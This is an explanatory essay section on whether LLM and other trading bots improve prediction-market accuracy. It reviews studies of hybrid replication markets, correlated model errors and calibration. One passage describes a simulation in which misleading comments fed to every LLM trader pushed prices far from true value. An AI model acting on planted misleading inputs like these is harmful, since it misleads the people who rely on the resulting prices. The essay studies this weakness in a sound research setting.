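The head-to-head score also doesn't measure how much a bot would improve a price that other people have already helped to set. A very accurate bot might have only the information the other traders have, in which case its bets wouldn't improve the price. A bot with a poor average score could still be useful if it bet only when it had found information the others had missed, such as a table of election results in Amharic.

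## What happens when humans and machines trade in one market

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an LLM system that did worse than the market prices on questions from liquid prediction markets. But combining its forecasts with the prices gave better results than the prices alone, so the forecasts contained information that the prices did not.

In that test, researchers combined the human and machine forecasts, but a shared market combines them through bets. The result depends on how much money each side has and whether both sides make the same mistakes.

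### A bot with a budget

*Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2021) proposed giving a forecasting model a budget and letting it trade against people. The paper compared The Economist's statistical model of the 2020 US presidential election with prices on PredictIt, a real-money market, in 13 battleground states. Over seven months the two were about equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.1523 for the model and 0.1539 for the market. A simple average of them did better, scoring 0.1499, because they went wrong in different states. The model gave the Democrats a 78% chance in Florida, which they lost, while market prices gave them too low a chance in Minnesota and New Hampshire, which they won comfortably.

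The proposed bot uses the model's probability as its estimate, and offers to buy shares below that price and sell them above it. With $1,000 and an estimate of 30%, it might offer to buy 48 shares at $0.29 and sell 46 at $0.31. If somebody sells it all 48, it lowers both prices by a cent. People who disagree with the model can therefore always trade with the bot, which is roughly what Yuna wanted from sports bots on Manifold.

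A bot's influence on the price grows when it makes money and shrinks when it loses money. If everyone in a market bets by the Kelly criterion, the price settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If people with M9,000 in total believe 50% and a bot with M1,000 believes 80%, the price is 53%. If the event happens, the bot ends up with M1,509, or 15% of the total. If it doesn't, the bot keeps M426, or 4%. One losing bet can therefore cut a bot's influence by more than half, but the full loss comes only when the question resolves.

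Sethi and colleagues tested such a bot on PredictIt's past prices, with $1,000 for each state. It made a profit of $2,045, or 16%. On the eve of the election, its holdings were worth almost exactly what it had started with, so nearly all the profit depended on the results. If Biden had lost Wisconsin and either Georgia or Arizona, the bot would have lost money. The test assumed that the bot's trades didn't move prices, so it can't show how human traders would have reacted.

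### The replication markets

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) report the closest thing to a direct test with people in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*. In April 2023 they ran markets on whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. Ninety-seven researchers took part in six 12-hour events, each covering five findings from a different field. The results of the 30 repeat studies were not yet public.

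The team trained the machine traders, which weren't LLMs, on the outcomes of 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and details of its authors. The human traders could read the full papers. Every field had a hybrid and a machine-only market, but only three fields had a human-only one. The table gives the average distance between the final price and the outcome. Lower is better, and a price of 50% on every finding would get 0.5.

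| Field | Humans only | Hybrid | Machines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| Marketing | – | 0.490 | 0.430 |
| Political science | – | 0.386 | 0.480 |
| Education | – | 0.488 | 0.458 |

The table doesn't support Chakravorti and colleagues' conclusion that hybrid markets consistently matched or beat both human-only and machine-only markets. Humans alone did much better than the hybrid in psychology, and machines alone did better than it in marketing and education. The hybrid's one clear win over humans, in sociology, depends on a single finding. The published human-only price for that finding is 23%, yet it is counted in the same table as a prediction of success. If the price was 77%, the human error in sociology falls to 0.428, about the same as the hybrid's.

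None of the three versions predicted well. On the 15 findings that all of them covered, the published prices give Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.262 for machines, 0.258 for hybrids and 0.244 for humans. Predicting 50% every time would have scored 0.25. In a public review, *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chocolate Lobster (a pseudonym), Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that the machine-only market predicted that all 30 findings would replicate, which makes it easy to beat. They add that the paper gives no estimates of uncertainty, and that five findings per field are too few to tell the versions apart.

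Machine traders may have made some prices less accurate. On six findings, prices favored failure in the human-only market and success in the hybrid market, and four of the six failed. For one failed psychology finding, the price was 17% with humans alone and 57% with machines present. Each machine trader had $500 and each person had $25 per market. The team tuned other settings to balance the two sides, but it chose the $500 so that no machine would run out of money. Bad machine traders therefore couldn't lose their influence as Sethi and colleagues intended.

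The people weren't independent of the machines either. Some told the researchers that they had looked at price movements before buying, and the machines' trades had helped set those prices. Chakravorti and colleagues cite an experiment by Fügener and others in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the crowd less accurate, because people's judgements became more alike.

### Why ten bots can count as fewer than two

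Suppose N forecasters are equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ², and any two of them have an error correlation of ρ. The error variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

If their errors were independent, it would be σ²/N. The group is therefore only as good as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten bots with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A thousand of them count as 2.0, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ.

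Ten bots trade with ten budgets, even if they tend to make the same errors. Suppose they share a market with ten people, and every trader is equally accurate, with an error variance of 1. The people's errors are independent of each other and of the bots' errors, but the bots' errors have a correlation of about 0.5 with each other. The average of the people's forecasts then has an error variance of 0.10. A price that weights all twenty traders equally has a variance of 0.16, so adding the bots makes it less accurate. Giving the bots 15% of the total weight would instead reduce the variance to 0.085.

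People read the same news, though, so their errors are correlated too. If that correlation is 0.2, the variance is 0.28 for the people alone and 0.21 with the bots added at equal weight. So even very similar bots can help when the people are also fairly similar, provided the bots' errors aren't correlated with the people's.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* uses the same formula. In its main experiment, ten copies of a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, traded on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent traders. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy working alone 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Ten independent traders who were each right 70%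 of the time should have had the correct majority on about 90% of questions. Varying the number of copies from five to forty made no clear difference.

Different models agreed less, with a correlation of 0.40 across four model families, so ten such traders would count as 2.2 independent ones. Much of the similarity seems to come from preference optimisation, a late stage of training that pushes a model towards the answers people prefer. In one set of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving the traders different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

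The experiment tested small models on questions about settled facts, and a test of misconceptions may exaggerate how often models fail together. It included no human traders, so it can't show whether LLMs are more alike than people. Metaculus's 274 bots did far worse as a team than the best ten, but the cause could as easily be weak bots as shared errors.

### Simulations with a known true value

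Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, initially got a much more favourable result. They simulated trading in one asset whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and then fell to 90. As they replaced more of the noise traders, who buy and sell at random, with LLMs, the price followed the true value more closely. With LLMs only, the average gap between the price and the true value was about 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model.

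The LLMs had an easy job because they could see a signal of the asset's fair value. They only had to compare it with the price and buy or sell accordingly, and agreeing with each other made the correction faster. The TruthfulQA traders had to work out the answer themselves, so when they agreed on a wrong one, nothing corrected the price. The LLMs also replaced noise traders, and it is easier to do better than someone who trades at random than a Manifold user who has read the resolution criteria.

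The favourable result disappeared when Ross and colleagues added misleading commentary. They gave every LLM eight comments in each round, all claiming that the fair-value signal was 25–30% too high. In markets with only LLMs, the average gap grew to between five and seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. Adding more LLMs made the problem worse because they had all read the same comments.

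Operators also can't count on newer models to fix this. In a separate experiment, seven LLMs responded to 64 trading scenarios, and Ross and colleagues examined the variation in their behaviour that the gap between price and value didn't explain. More capable models were more alike in this unexplained variation, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging any number of models could remove only about half of it, so by the formula above, the whole group would count as about two independent traders. If most operators move to the strongest models, mixing brands may therefore help less than the TruthfulQA results suggest.

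### How much damage a few bad traders can do

A very small number of traders can ruin a market's accuracy if they lose nothing by being wrong. *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration* (Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues, 2023) simulated ten versions of a replication market with 1,080 trained machine traders, then added about one trader (0.1% of the total) that always bought the wrong answer. Accuracy was measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes the market found. The score fell from between 0.65 and 0.84 to below 0.35 in all ten versions. Adding the same number of traders that always bought the right answer raised it to about 0.9.

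One bad trader in a thousand sounds more alarming than it is, because on average only about 20 to 45 of the trained traders took part in each market, so the bad trader was closer to one in thirty. Training had also removed traders that lost money, but the researchers added the bad ones afterwards, so this filter didn't apply to them.

The TruthfulQA market held up better, and was still right 59% of the time when half of its traders were instructed to bet against the truth. Traders carried their winnings and losses from one question to the next, so those who kept betting on wrong answers had less and less to bet. The usual defence of open entry on Manifold, that bad bots lose their mana, depends on the same process. It works quickly when fifty questions resolve one after another, but slowly when questions take years to resolve.

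### Profit and information in live markets

AIs have reportedly made large profits in real markets, but the evidence about their accuracy is much weaker. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the founder of one forecasting company said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US real-money prediction market. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

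If these figures are right, the AIs must have found many wrong prices, but they didn't necessarily forecast better than the best people. A person might spend hours finding a mispriced market and can then put only a few thousand dollars into it before the price corrects. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets a week. The first founder didn't expect to repeat his success, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar AIs were now competing for the rest.

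Those trades probably improved some prices, especially in markets nobody else was watching. A bot that reacts to a goal one second before the next trader also profits, but it improves the price for only that second. Speed is valuable enough on Polymarket that the company introduced its taker fees partly to discourage bots. Arbitrage is somewhere between the two in how much it improves prices, since two matching prices can both be wrong.

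*AIA Forecaster* tests whether combining a bot's estimate with the market price improves on the price alone, which is closer to what matters for a shared forecast. Harford reports that AI systems forecast interest rate decisions as well as the market does, but this doesn't show whether combining the two would help. The AI systems could have matched the market by copying it, or by making different mistakes, in which case an average would beat both.

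Most human traders may not be adding information either. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that 3% of traders produce the market's accuracy while the majority pay for it. This is equally consistent with a few good bots or a few good humans doing most of the correcting. Either way, the accurate minority needs the others to keep trading. If people give up on markets full of bots, as some of Manifold's sports bettors reportedly did, correcting prices becomes less profitable for the bots too.

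### The calibration baseline

Dickerson, Shinitzky and three colleagues examined about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus in one of the largest studies of forecasting accuracy so far, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in 2026. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarizes their finding that events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time.

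Decker (2026) objects in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that good calibration is a low standard. A market that gave every sports team a 50% chance of winning would be perfectly calibrated but provide no information about which team would win. So a bot could make prices much more informative without changing their calibration.

The study's abstract lists comparisons between platforms, subjects and time horizons, but not between bots and people. An earlier version, *The knowability of the future*, credits the results to the "aggregation of human judgment", even though Manifold's prices include bets by bots. The overall result therefore can't serve as a human-only baseline, but it does show that markets open to bots can be well calibrated, which is evidence against the idea that bots generally ruin prices.

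The averages also don't show errors in particular subjects. Belizovsky (2026) writes in *Tel Aviv University Study*, a Hebrew report on the research, that forecasts were too high for technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low for elections. The technology result seems to contradict Alexander's argument that forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. Both could be true if companies often miss launch dates while AI systems pass tests earlier than expected. In that case, a bot that lowered its forecasts for every technology question would make money on product launches but push prices on AI progress further from the truth.

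### AI questions on Manifold

None of these studies measured how LLM bots affect the accuracy of Manifold's prices on AI questions. No LLMs traded in the replication markets, no people traded in the simulations, and the PNAS abstract doesn't report separate results for bots.

The favourable simulation is most relevant to AI questions with a public number to check, such as a benchmark score. Even there, bots can share an outdated fact. In the ARC-AGI-2 market, a second bot repeated Terminator2's mistake about the best score weeks after people had corrected it. The question of whether AI will transform the economy by 2040 has no such number, and bots built on similar models may agree for reasons that have little to do with evidence. It would also take many years for their losses to reduce their influence.

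Manifold's public records would allow a partial test of whether bots make prices more accurate. Because the site labels many bots, researchers could check whether each bot's bets on resolved AI questions moved the price towards the outcome. They would also have to check whether the price stayed there, since a bot that beats a human by a second would otherwise get credit for the whole correction. The test would still leave out people who saw a bot in the market and decided not to bet.
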